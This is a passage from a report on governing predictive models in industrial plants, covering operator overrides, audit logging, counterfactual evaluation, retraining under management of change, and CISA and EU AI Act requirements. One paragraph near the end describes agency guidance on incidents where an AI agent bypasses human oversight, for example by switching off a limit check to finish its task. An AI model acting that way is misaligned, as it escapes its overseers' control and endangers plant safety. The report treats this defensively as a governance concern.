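But a crew can also leave a working model off for too long. The steam-header model is worth about $4.3 million a year. If the crew switched it off after one bad night and nobody reviewed the decision for three months, the plant would lose more than $1 million.

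Setting a target for running time can hide the problem. An operator could narrow the permitted feed range to between 19.9 and 20.1 tonnes, which would leave the model switched on but barely able to change the feed. The Chemical Engineer's *Making APC Work* recommends measuring actual performance and not just running time. For the reactor, that could mean recording how often the model reaches a limit that an operator has tightened.

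### Operators who hesitate

The opposite problem is an operator who has doubts but doesn't act on them, as happened at ENEOS and Marshall. Neither case shows that paperwork caused the hesitation, and there is little evidence on this point. Still, having to give a reason on a form before the model stops could plausibly delay a decision, especially at night and for a junior operator.

The break-even rule for acting on alerts also determines how much doubt justifies suspending the model. If a shift without the reactor model costs $6,000 and a serious mistake by the model would cost $100,000, suspending it for the shift is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a mistake is above 6 per cent. If operators suspended it only when that chance was 10 per cent, nine in ten suspensions would turn out to be unnecessary, but the plant would still save money on average. If a manager asked operators to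 defend every unnecessary suspension, they would learn to wait too long.

The stop button should therefore work immediately, with the operator giving a reason afterwards. Choosing from four or five reasons, such as "sensor fault" or "does not match the field reading", takes a few seconds and gives the model owner something to investigate. The list should include "not sure". If the plant later scored these decisions by counting unnecessary overrides, it would discourage useful ones.

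### Time limits borrowed from safety bypasses

Plants already manage a similar problem with their safety instrumented systems. Maintenance staff sometimes have to bypass part of such a system, for example to test a sensor, and a forgotten bypass can leave the plant unprotected for months. Plants commonly require a permit that records the approver, the reason, the temporary protection and when the bypass must end. The control room keeps a list of active bypasses, and each crew passes it on at the shift change.

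The two cases differ in one important way. A bypass removes protection, so it should need approval before it starts. Suspending a predictive model usually returns the plant to ordinary control, so an operator should be able to do it without approval. What a plant can borrow is the rule that somebody must approve an extension:

| Length of suspension | Who decides | What they must record |
|---|---|---|
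| Until the end of the shift | Board operator | A short reason, after the model is off |
| Up to three days | Shift supervisor, with advice from the model owner | The suspected fault and who is working on it |
| Longer | Plant manager | A repair date, or a decision to withdraw the model |

When an override expires, the system should prompt the operator to decide whether to restart the model, and leave it off until they do. In the night alert, the flow meter might still have been broken at the end of the shift. A timer that restarted the model automatically would then have brought back the same false forecasts, perhaps for a new crew that didn't know about them.

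Loosening the model's limits is much closer to a safety bypass. An engineer who raises the total change allowed in the feed from 2 tonnes to 4 removes a protection, and should need a permit, a second person's approval and an end time before the new limit takes effect. The same applies to suspending a model if the plant has reduced its crew or removed an alarm because it was relying on the model.

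### A right to override for city systems

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a more formal version for automated power grids, buildings and traffic signals. It gives the power to interrupt a system to people outside the control room as well:

| Level | Who may act | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
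| 2 | Designated city official | A measure of fairness, access or service has crossed its threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | Standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident may request an override. An engineer may act before all the evidence is in if immediate harm is plausible, but must log the decision for review. At every level, the system may switch only to a fallback the city has already tested, such as fixed-time traffic signals.

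One threshold compares how much harm two groups suffer in proportion to their needs. If customers with medical needs lose 6 per cent of their electricity in a power cut and everyone else loses 4 per cent, the ratio is 1.5. The suggested limit is 1.2, so the city could override the controller. Another threshold is 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day, for example from lifts that don't work.

Mushkani tested the scheme in three simulations. In the first, the grid had to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours of demand. The ordinary controller produced a ratio of 5.61 against protected customers, and the fallback reduced it to 0.69 with the same total cut. In the second, at a community centre, an override spared older visitors two cold hours and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours. In the third, at a set of road junctions, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average vehicle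 delay rose by 6 seconds.

The fallbacks worked as their designer intended, but the simulated overrides followed fixed rules and the data were synthetic, so these results don't show whether a real board would use its power well. The thresholds are illustrations, and each city would have to revise them. The limit for predicted hazards is one in 10,000 hours, or about one event every 14 months, which would be far too high for an event that could kill somebody in a chemical plant.

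A plant could still adopt the scheme's main idea, that a longer interruption needs approval from a broader group. The four-hour limit would need adjusting to the plant's shifts, because a stop at 02:22 would expire at 06:22, when the model owner may still be asleep and the operator is preparing to hand over. A board of outsiders couldn't decide in twelve minutes whether to cut the reactor feed, but it could reasonably question a model that saves steam by sending more gas to a flare beside homes.

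## Keeping records and auditing decisions afterwards

A plant can learn whether an operator was right to accept or override a recommendation only if someone can reconstruct the decision afterwards. Investigators could only partly reconstruct the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission-grid operators, voltages rose fast and generators disconnected in a cascade. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the expert panel as saying that it couldn't establish why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings, and that some of the data was too poorly synchronised to show the exact order of events.

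### What a record has to hold

For the imaginary night alert, a sufficient record would look like this:

| Field | Entry | What reviewers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from one master clock | Calculated 02:10:00, displayed 02:10:02 | Whether the operator acted before or after the alert |
| Inputs, as the model received them | Cooling-water flow 20 tonnes an hour; reactor 150 °C | Whether the sensor or the model was at fault |
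| Model version | Version 3.2, trained on data up to March | Whether a later version has already fixed the problem |
| Output and uncertainty | 70 per cent chance of 160 °C within 40 minutes, 25 at the earliest; cut feed to 18 tonnes | Whether upsets follow 70 per cent of such forecasts |
| What the screen showed | Forecast, flat temperature trend, flow meter as main reason | What the operator could have known |
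| Response and reason | Acknowledged 02:12; field gauge normal; rejected 02:22, "sensor fault" | Whether the operator checked the alert or ignored it |
| Commands sent | None to the feed; model switched off 02:22 | Whether the plant did what people decided |
| Outcome | Reactor stayed at 150 °C; technician confirmed the faulty meter at 09:40 | Who was right |

The model needs its own identity in the log, separate from any person's or machine's, as CISA advises. If the model changed the feed under the board operator's login, reviewers would blame the operator for the model's decision. The plant should also save the exact inputs the model received, because a historian that stores a value only when it changes may not contain them.

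A simple test of a record is to run the saved version of the model on the saved inputs and see whether it gives 70 per cent again. *Brain API* (2026), which describes software that controls what AI agents may do, reports a similar test in which the records alone were enough to re-derive all ten decisions. It also lists six questions an auditor might ask. The full records were enough to answer all six, but an ordinary log of requests and verdicts was enough for only two. That log didn't show, for example, whether an acceptable alternative had been available. The comparison comes from the designers of the fuller record, but a similar gap is plausible in a plant, where a log entry containing only "feed cut rejected" would be of little use a month later.

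*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, its links to other systems and any human override. A plant will therefore probably have to join records from several systems, which is another reason for those systems to share one clock. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, was still a final draft in June 2026.

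Solozobov proposes recording more detail when more is at stake. The steam-header model could store a short entry for each of its 52,560 checks a year, a fuller one for each alert, and a complete record, with a copy of the screen, for each override or closed-loop command. At two kilobytes each, a year of short entries from forty such models would take only about four gigabytes. The EU AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that period would cover only about 25 steam upsets, so the plant has its own reasons to keep logs for longer.

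Reviewers also need to know that nobody has edited the record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs, which help developers find faults, from audit records, which serve as evidence and must be complete and reveal tampering. One common method adds a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry then invalidates every code that follows. The codes can't stop an intruder from deleting the file or adding false entries, so a copy should go to write-once storage. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) also lists this option.

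### Choosing which decisions to review

Most plants investigate incidents anyway. An investigation starts with a bad outcome and works back through all the records to find its causes. It can't show how often the model or the crew is right, because it leaves out the days when nothing went wrong. Some of those days were lucky escapes, in which the crew accepted bad advice and the plant happened to tolerate it. Two other reviews are needed:

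| Review | Cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Routine sample | Random accepted recommendations and alerts; every upset, with or without an alert | Estimate how often the model and the crew are right |
| Override audit | Every override, or a random share of them | Find out what made operators doubt the model, and whether they were right |
| Incident investigation | One event and everything recorded around it | Find causes and prevent a repeat |

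Accepted recommendations take the most work to audit because few of them are wrong. With the 80 per cent check described earlier, operators would accept about 912 of the reactor model's 1,000 recommendations a year, and 10 of those would be wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would have a three in ten chance of including none of the 10. Reviewers would need to sample about 240 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

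Reviewers can improve their chances of finding errors by also checking suspicious cases, such as large changes that an operator accepted within seconds. They have to keep these cases separate from the random sample, or the estimated error rate will be too high. If they find one error in a random sample of 100 from a year's roughly 900 acceptances, the best estimate is about nine errors a year.

Randomly sampling the checks at which the model gave no warning is a poor way to find missed upsets. The steam model gives no warning at 51,990 checks a year and misses an upset at five of them, so a sample of 500 would have less than a 5 per cent chance of including a miss. It is much better for reviewers to start from the plant's own data. They can list every pressure collapse, low-pressure alarm and unplanned boiler start, along with dips that recovered by themselves, and look up what the model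 showed in the minutes before each.

### An audit of 200 recommendations

Suppose reviewers audit all 200 recommendations that a distillation column's model made in three months, and manage to establish which were right:

| | Operator accepted | Operator overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 150 | 25 | 175 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The operators made the right decision in 165 cases (150 + 15), or 82.5 per cent. The model alone was right in 175 cases, or 87.5 per cent. A manager who looked only at these percentages might conclude that the operators' overrides were doing harm and should stop.

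The two kinds of error don't cost the same, though. Suppose a needless override costs $1,000 in lost production and accepting a wrong recommendation costs $10,000. The team's errors then cost 25 × $1,000 + 10 × $10,000 = $125,000. Without the operators, all 25 wrong recommendations would have gone through, at a cost of $250,000. The operators halved the cost even though there were 35 errors with them and only 25 without. They reduce the cost whenever a wrong acceptance costs more than 1.67 times as much as a needless override.

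The override rate, here 20 per cent, is a poor measure of a crew's judgement on its own. A crew with that rate would have a cost of only 15 if it overrode all 25 wrong recommendations and 15 right ones, about 235 if it overrode at random, and 290 if it overrode 40 right recommendations and no wrong ones. A target for the override rate could therefore push a good crew and a bad one to change their rates in the same direction.

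The override audit alone would also have given a poor picture of this crew. It would have found that 25 of 40 overrides were needless but missed the 10 wrong acceptances, which account for 100 of the 125 units. The comparison between the team and the model, however, depends entirely on the overrides, because accepted recommendations have the same effect with or without the operators. If reviewers had wrongly classified 10 of the overrides as justified, the operators' advantage would fall from 125 units to 15. Reviewers therefore need the most careful evidence for the overrides.

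The audit also shows that operators caught 15 of the 25 wrong recommendations, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 39 to 79 per cent, so a change of ten percentage points by the next quarter could easily be due to chance. The cost calculation also assumes that an operator who rejected bad advice then chose a good setting, so reviewers should check what the operator did instead.

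### When a forecast prompts action and nothing happens

Reviewers often can't tell which recommendations were right, because an upset that operators prevented looks like a false alert in the records. The plant has no record of what would have happened without the operators' action (the counterfactual).

The effect on the model's apparent performance can be severe. The steam model raises 570 alerts a year, of which 45 are true. Suppose the standby boiler always prevents the upset when operators respond, and reviewers count an alert as true only if an upset follows:

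| | Nobody responds | Response to 60% of alerts | Response to every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsets after an alert | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| Upsets without an alert | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Apparent share of alerts that are true | 7.9% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 78% | 0% |

Every column describes the same model. When the response to its alerts is perfect, the model seems to have missed every upset and raised only false alerts, although it helped to prevent 45 upsets. An owner who believed these figures might withdraw the model.

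Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same problem in hospitals, where a correct alert can look like a false alarm because treatment prevented the predicted outcome. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the effect in simulations. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was about 40 per cent below its true value, and the apparent share of its alerts that were correct was about 65 per cent below. An article on Reliabilityweb points out a similar difficulty in maintenance, where a better programme leaves engineers fewer failures to learn from.

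Responding to a false forecast can also make it look true. If a model predicts that a pump will fail and a technician replaces it early, the database may record the replacement as a failure. The next version of the model then learns that pumps in this condition fail. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that denies a treatment to patients whom a model predicts will die. Their deaths then seem to confirm the forecast.

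Silent periods are less affected. Ansari and colleagues show that the measured share of correct silences stays unbiased if the model influences people only through its alerts. Under that condition, reviewers can trust the steam header's count of five missed upsets. But the condition would fail if operators watched the pressure less closely when the model was silent, as automation bias predicts.

The simplest precaution is to let reviewers classify an alert as unresolved. Suppose operators dismissed 44 of 50 steam alerts and started the boiler after the other six, and no upset followed in any case. The six are unresolved, so between 0 and 12 per cent of the alerts were true. If the separate gauge already showed falling pressure in four of the six cases, the best estimate is 8 per cent. Auditors can therefore reuse the reading the operator took to verify the alert, if someone recorded it.

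### Estimating what would have happened

**Simulation replay.** Engineers can restore the plant's recorded state in a simulator and run it forward with and without the operator's action. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated robot arms, restarting runs from saved points 128,340 times. They first checked that a restart with random disturbances switched off reproduced the original run. A plant should likewise replay a steam alert with the operator's boiler start included and compare the simulated pressure with the recorded one. Engineers should wait until the two match before removing the boiler start to see whether the pressure collapses.

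The robot study also shows why an audit should check whether an alert was useful as well as correct. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a saved point from which the robot would probably have succeeded if it had carried on. Adding a scripted recovery move raised this to 34. When the only response was to stop and start again, needless restarts outweighed the savings from early stops once false alarms occurred in more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs, even with an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once.

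A simulator can reproduce past outcomes accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened under a different decision. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) used a standard set of engine data in which every engine runs until it fails. The data contained no maintenance, so the effect of an overhaul had to be assumed. A plant that always starts the boiler has the opposite problem, because it has no recent data on what happens when the boiler isn't started.

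The plant can run a shadow period, in which it hides some alerts from operators and watches what follows. These cases are called a hold-out set. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) describes the difficulty of choosing the set's size, because a small set gives a poor estimate and a large one leaves more cases without the model's help.

Hiding a random tenth of the steam alerts would hide 57 a year, four or five of them true, and would cost the plant about $430,000. If four upsets followed, the share of alerts that are true could still be anywhere between 2 and 17 per cent. That is a lot of money for such an imprecise estimate, and where an upset could injure somebody, the plant shouldn't hide alerts at all. It is cheapest to collect this evidence during the shadow trial, which the model needs anyway before it goes into service.

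A company with several similar units can use the model on some of them, chosen at random, and compare the results with the rest. Suppose one steam header has 50 upsets a year without the model and an identical one has 23 with it. The company would need about nine months to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If upsets were ten times rarer, it would need almost eight years. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) likewise finds that some experiments testing whether predictions change outcomes have too few cases to detect the effect. Real units also differ in age, load and crew, so swapping the model between them partway through helps to separate its effect from those differences.

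Ansari and colleagues also propose a statistical correction, which in its simplest form adds back the upsets that the model prevented. If the steam header had 50 upsets a year before the model and 23 afterwards, the model prevented 27. Adding these to the 18 upsets that followed an alert gives the correct total of 45 true alerts. But this works only if nothing else has changed. If a new pump had meanwhile cut the number of upsets expected without the model from 50 to 40, the calculation would count ten true alerts too many. Their full method estimates the effect of the response itself, which requires data on everything that influences both the decision to respond and the outcome. The full method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas the steam model makes one every ten minutes.

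### Hindsight and blame

Reviewers who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. This hindsight bias can make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. During start-up, only 5 of the steam model's 405 alerts a year are true, so the protocol's default is to leave the boiler off. An operator who follows this default will be right 400 times, and an upset will occur after each of the other five alerts. A reviewer who sees only those five could easily conclude that operators are ignoring warnings.

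To reduce the bias, one person can prepare the record up to the moment of the decision and hide the outcome. A second person, who knows the process, writes down what they would have done before seeing what happened. Mixing in cases that ended well stops the reviewer from assuming that every case went wrong. This procedure depends on knowing what the screen showed, because trends drawn later from the full data may include information that the operator didn't have. It won't work for an incident that everyone at the plant has heard about, so the best protection in that case is a reviewer from another site.

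Blame is harder to deal with because the log contains names. In the audit of 200 recommendations, 25 of the 40 overrides were needless. If managers criticised operators for those and the operators began accepting every recommendation, the cost would double from 125 to 250. Operators could also protect themselves by choosing the listed reason that attracts the fewest questions, and the model owner would lose the most useful information in the record.

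Individual operators usually make too few of these overrides to be compared reliably. If eight equally good operators made five each, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one had no justified overrides through bad luck alone, so ranking them would probably single out someone who had done nothing wrong.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers a different field, but its checklist includes the useful question of whether the organisation has defined who may read, query or export the logs. A plant could show auditors an operator's role and shift but not their name, keep names under separate control, and release them only for an incident investigation or when there is evidence of deliberate harm. Operators should be able to see their own records and add comments. These rules need to be in writing before recording starts, because people are unlikely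 to trust a promise made after an accident.

A company can protect individuals and still act on what it finds in the records. Before the Marshall rupture, control-room staff were used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, and a regular audit could have revealed this. Management could then have addressed the fact that the rule wasn't working, without singling out one operator.

### Predicting operators' success from their logs

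Plants already record operators' manual actions but rarely analyse them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such records could predict who would handle an alarm correctly. They used logs from 87 of the 92 participants in the formaldehyde simulator experiment, each of whom faced three faults. The logs recorded how quickly people reacted, how many alarms sounded, how many they acknowledged, and how many displays and procedures they opened. The researchers also included the type of fault and the kind of support each person had.

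They compared logistic regression, which gives each factor a weight and turns the total into a probability, with a Bayesian network, which represents how the factors depend on one another. In tests on 1,000 random splits of the data, the best Bayesian network classified 89.5 per cent of episodes correctly. It caught 77.8 per cent of the failures, and 83.8 per cent of the failures it predicted were real.

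This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 72 per cent of the episodes ended in success, so always predicting success would have been right that often. The success rates reported for each fault suggest that someone who knew only which fault had occurred could have been right about 82 per cent of the time. The logs therefore added perhaps seven or eight percentage points to the accuracy. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by the type of fault. Reaction time had no predictive value in the Bayesian network.

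The result also can't serve as an early warning, because most of the measures are totals for the whole episode. Failing to control the plant also causes more alarms. Amazu and colleagues hope that such predictions will let plants support operators in time, but that would require a model that works from the first few minutes of an event.

The two methods gave different answers about which support worked best for the hardest fault. The Bayesian network estimated a 52 per cent chance of success with prioritised alarms and paper procedures, compared with 31 per cent with AI advice. Logistic regression estimated 38 and 45 per cent respectively. A plant judging its staff or its tools could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on which model it used.

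Amazu and colleagues present logs as less intrusive than eye trackers or caps that measure brain activity. Logs are less intrusive physically, but an operator can't opt out of the control system's log the way they can take off a cap. The paper doesn't discuss surveillance, although a model that estimates each person's chance of making a mistake could easily be used in decisions about shifts, pay or dismissal.

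The model would also wrongly flag many people who had done well, because failures are much rarer in a real plant than in the simulator. If 2 per cent of alarm responses failed, then out of 1,000 responses the model would correctly flag about 16 of the 20 failures and wrongly flag about 57 of the 980 successes, so almost four in five flags would be false. The strongest predictors were the number of alarms and the type of fault, so a plant would learn more by removing the names and using such a model to find which situations overwhelm its crews.

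## Assigning responsibility and controlling changes

An audit helps only if somebody has the authority to act on its findings. Suppose reviewers find that the steam-header model has started to miss more upsets. The model owner may want to retrain it, the operations manager may prefer a lower alert threshold, and the crew may want it switched off in the meantime. Before the model goes into service, the plant should settle who makes each of these decisions.

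### One owner for each decision

A plant might divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Owner | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| When to propose retraining or withdrawal | Model owner | Process engineer reports changes to the plant |
| Alert threshold | Operations manager | Process engineer estimates missed upsets and false alerts |
| What the crew does after an alert | One named shift supervisor | Board operators try the procedure in a drill |
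| Limits on what the model may change | Process-safety engineer | A second engineer checks them |
| Stopping the model | Board operator on duty | Nobody beforehand |
| Installing a new version | Operations manager | Model owner, process engineer and a board operator review it |
| Audit | A reviewer from outside operations and the model team | Plant manager receives the report |

One person shouldn't hold all of these powers, because a change can improve one measure while harming the plant. Suppose the company judges the model owner by the share of alerts that are true. A higher threshold might cut false alerts from 525 to 53 a year and true ones from 45 to 30. The share of true alerts would rise from 7.9 to 36 per cent, but the plant would lose about $1.4 million a year because 15 more upsets would happen without warning. An owner who also ran the audit could report this as an improvement.

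An operations manager under pressure to meet a production target has a conflict of interest, so the process-safety engineer should set any limit that protects people. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, makes a similar separation in its framework for banks' use of AI, listing internal audit and independent challenge separately from governance and accountability.

Dividing the work too finely can leave each group knowing only part of a problem. This happened at FirstEnergy before the 2003 blackout, when computer staff restarted the alarm server without asking the operators whether alarms were arriving. Every decision therefore needs one owner, and each owner needs to know what information to expect from the others. A small waterworks may have only one engineer to fill several of these roles, but it could still ask a neighbouring utility to do the audit and let the operator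 on duty stop the model.

### Retraining as a change to the plant

Chemical plants already control modifications through management of change, in which qualified people review a change before anyone makes it. In 1974, workers at a plant in Flixborough, England, removed a leaking reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, but nobody properly checked whether the pipe could take the load. It failed, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people.

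In the United States, this procedure is a legal duty for plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals. Under the process safety management standard of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, the employer must consider five things before a change:

1. its technical basis
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any changes needed to operating procedures
4. how long it will last
5. who has to authorise it

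The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires sites with major accident hazards to manage changes too.

The OSHA standard covers changes to technology, equipment and procedures but has no provisions specific to machine learning. It exempts a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a valve for one that meets the same specification. A retrained model probably does not qualify, because it can respond differently from the old version to the same readings. It is less clear whether the standard covers a purely advisory model, but it makes sense to put one through the same change procedure if operators act on its advice.

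| Change | What can go wrong | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the same inputs | New errors in situations the old version handled well | Fixed tests, then approval |
| New input | Operators may lose their independent check | Full review |
| New alert threshold | More missed upsets or more false alerts | Full review, including costs |
| Supplier's update | The model behaves differently and nobody at the plant knows why | Same as for a new version |
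| New pump, sensor or raw material | The model no longer fits the plant | Model owner assesses it before the work starts |

The change in the last row is easy to miss because it doesn't involve software, but such changes triggered most of the retraining at Liveline's factories. The form for any plant change should therefore include a field for listing the models that use the affected equipment. To fill it in, staff need an inventory of the plant's models and everything that relies on them, which CISA also recommends.

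Fully reviewing every retraining would be impractical. If forty models each needed retraining as often as Liveline's, about three times a quarter, the plant would have roughly ten new versions to review every week, and reviewers would soon approve them without reading. The plant could instead agree in advance to treat versions as routine if they keep the same inputs and limits and pass the same tests. All other versions would go to full review.

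### One retraining from request to rollback

In a hypothetical case, the plant fits a larger cooling-water pump, and the reactor model's forecasts start to run half a degree too high. The chart of average errors shows this after about a day, and the dashboard marks the model as not valid. The model owner retrains it on data from after the change and adds the temperature of the water leaving the jacket as an input. In tests, the new version makes 25 wrong recommendations in 1,000, compared with 50 for the old version before the pump change.

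At the review, a board operator points out that the crew uses that same thermometer to check the model's advice. If half of the new version's errors come from the thermometer, the check can't catch those, though it still catches 80 per cent of the rest. Of the 25 wrong recommendations, 25 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 15, would pass, compared with 10 under the old version and an independent check. Testing the model alone could not have shown that the more accurate version would let more wrong recommendations through.

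The reviewers ask the owner to leave the thermometer out. The version without it makes 30 errors in 1,000, but the independent check catches 24 of them, leaving only 6 undetected.

The owner then replays recorded faults, including the flow meter failure from the night alert, and runs the new version in shadow mode for four weeks. It makes about 77 recommendations in that time, and the reviewers have agreed to reject it if more than five are wrong. This rule would reject a version with a 15 per cent error rate 98 per cent of the time, and would wrongly reject one with a 3 per cent error rate about 3 per cent of the time. It would also pass about four in five versions with a 5 per cent error rate, so four weeks is too short to confirm a small improvement.

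The operations manager approves only this version and records its training data, inputs, test results and limits. The version is installed on a weekday morning, when the model owner and the process engineer are at work.

Before using the new version of the model, a crew replays about ten recorded cases, chosen mainly from those where the old and new versions disagree. Operators who have learned the old version's weak points don't yet know those of the new one. A crew that misses the session works without the model until it has replayed the cases.

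If the updated model fails, the rollback is to run without the model, with the PID controller holding 150 °C. Restoring the previous version, as software teams usually do, would bring back the half-degree error because that version doesn't fit the new pump. The approval should specify this rollback and the error rate that triggers it, and the crew should practise it before the installation.

### Updates from suppliers

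A supplier that hosts its model in the cloud could replace it overnight, and the crew might notice only that the alerts had changed. CISA's guidance lists several terms that a plant can negotiate beforehand. The supplier should describe the product's AI features, provide a list of its software components, and warn customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice. The plant should control when certain AI features are on and ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

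A plant also needs the right to refuse or postpone an update, and enough time to test it. If the supplier won't agree, the plant can keep the model in advisory mode, where an unexpected change can't affect the equipment unless an operator acts on the model's advice.

### What government agencies advise

Nine agencies from seven countries jointly published the voluntary CISA guidance in December 2025. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, which it defines as physical safety around systems that can harm people or property. It doesn't specify which humans, but it adds that people also make the tools for oversight and safety, which suggests that designers and managers share the responsibility with the operator.

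Where AI changes the control logic, CISA recommends setting points at which a person must step in, based on safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the state of the plant. For the reactor, the model might adjust the feed by itself between 18 and 22 tonnes an hour. The operator would decide if the model's proposed rate fell outside that range, if two thermometers gave conflicting readings, or if the plant entered start-up.

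CISA also advises plants to log the model's inputs and outputs and to set the performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. For the steam-header model, a run of 37 false alerts could be one such threshold. Existing safety and emergency procedures should cover how an AI system can fail and how to bypass it. CISA suggests putting an advisory system's recommendations through the existing change procedure, but this would be too slow for a steam warning.

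The guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* followed in spring 2026 with advice on AI agents, which can take a series of actions by themselves. NSA (2026), one of the US agencies behind it, describes it as covering critical infrastructure, and CISA (2026) lists accountability gaps among the new risks. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it focuses on systems in which several agents work together. In a plant, one agent might forecast an upset, another plan a response and a third write the new setpoint. If the log identified only the third agent, reviewers would go to the wrong owner, so the plant needs an owner for the whole chain.

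NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) followed in October. ("Super intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for AI.) Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that use them. They cover cases where an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that bypass human oversight or the limits on its task. In a plant, for example, an agent might switch off a limit check to finish its job. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work, so restarting it should require more than the operator's confirmation that the process is stable.

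NIST is also preparing a profile, a version of its general AI risk framework adapted to critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, explain that it should help infrastructure companies choose risk-management practices and state their requirements to developers and suppliers. They list predictable behaviour, explainability, gradual rather than sudden loss of function, and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. The two-page note sets no thresholds or tests. NIST's AI overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the profile as a concept note after an update on 30 September 2026, so plants can't yet use the profile to write a specification.

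### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. An industrial model can count as high-risk in two ways.

A model may be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for these models apply from 2 December 2027. Refineries and chemical plants aren't on that list. A model can also be a product that EU safety law covers and an outside body must assess, or a safety component of such a product. The rules for those models apply from 2 August 2028.

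The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore can't exempt a controller by calling it an optimiser if its failure would be dangerous.

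| System | Probable position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of dangerous pressure in a city's gas supply | High-risk, as a safety component of listed infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Saves pumping energy at a waterworks | Not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety | None |
| Protects a pressure vessel that needs outside certification | High-risk, as a safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
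| Recommends feed rates in a refinery | Usually outside the high-risk rules, unless it is a safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 if covered |

Borderline cases will be common. The steam-header model protects property if a pressure collapse would damage a compressor, but perhaps not if it would only interrupt production. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission released draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the same time as the amendments in July 2026.

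For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own model can be both. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also make people aware of automation bias and allow automatic logging.

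The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also retain the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives about the system before using it at work.

Retraining can change who holds these duties. Under the Act, a plant that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Changes that the original provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial, which is another reason to define a routine category of retraining. If the plant becomes the provider, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give the plant technical access. The original provider is exempt if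 it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

Systems in use before the relevant date have a grace period, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. The grace period also covers further units of the same type. The amending regulation gives no example of a significant change, so a plant that installs a model in 2027 and retrains it in 2028 should ask the supplier in writing which rules will apply.

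Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Technical standards would make compliance easier, because following one gives a presumption of compliance with the duties it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management for providers.

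### Machinery law and functional-safety standards

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as presses and packaging lines. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. An outside body must assess some safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. A company that substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means, can become subject to the manufacturer's duties.

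The 2026 amendments removed machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules to avoid duplication. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, points out that the Machinery Regulation's existing essential health and safety requirements still apply in full while the AI standards are missing.

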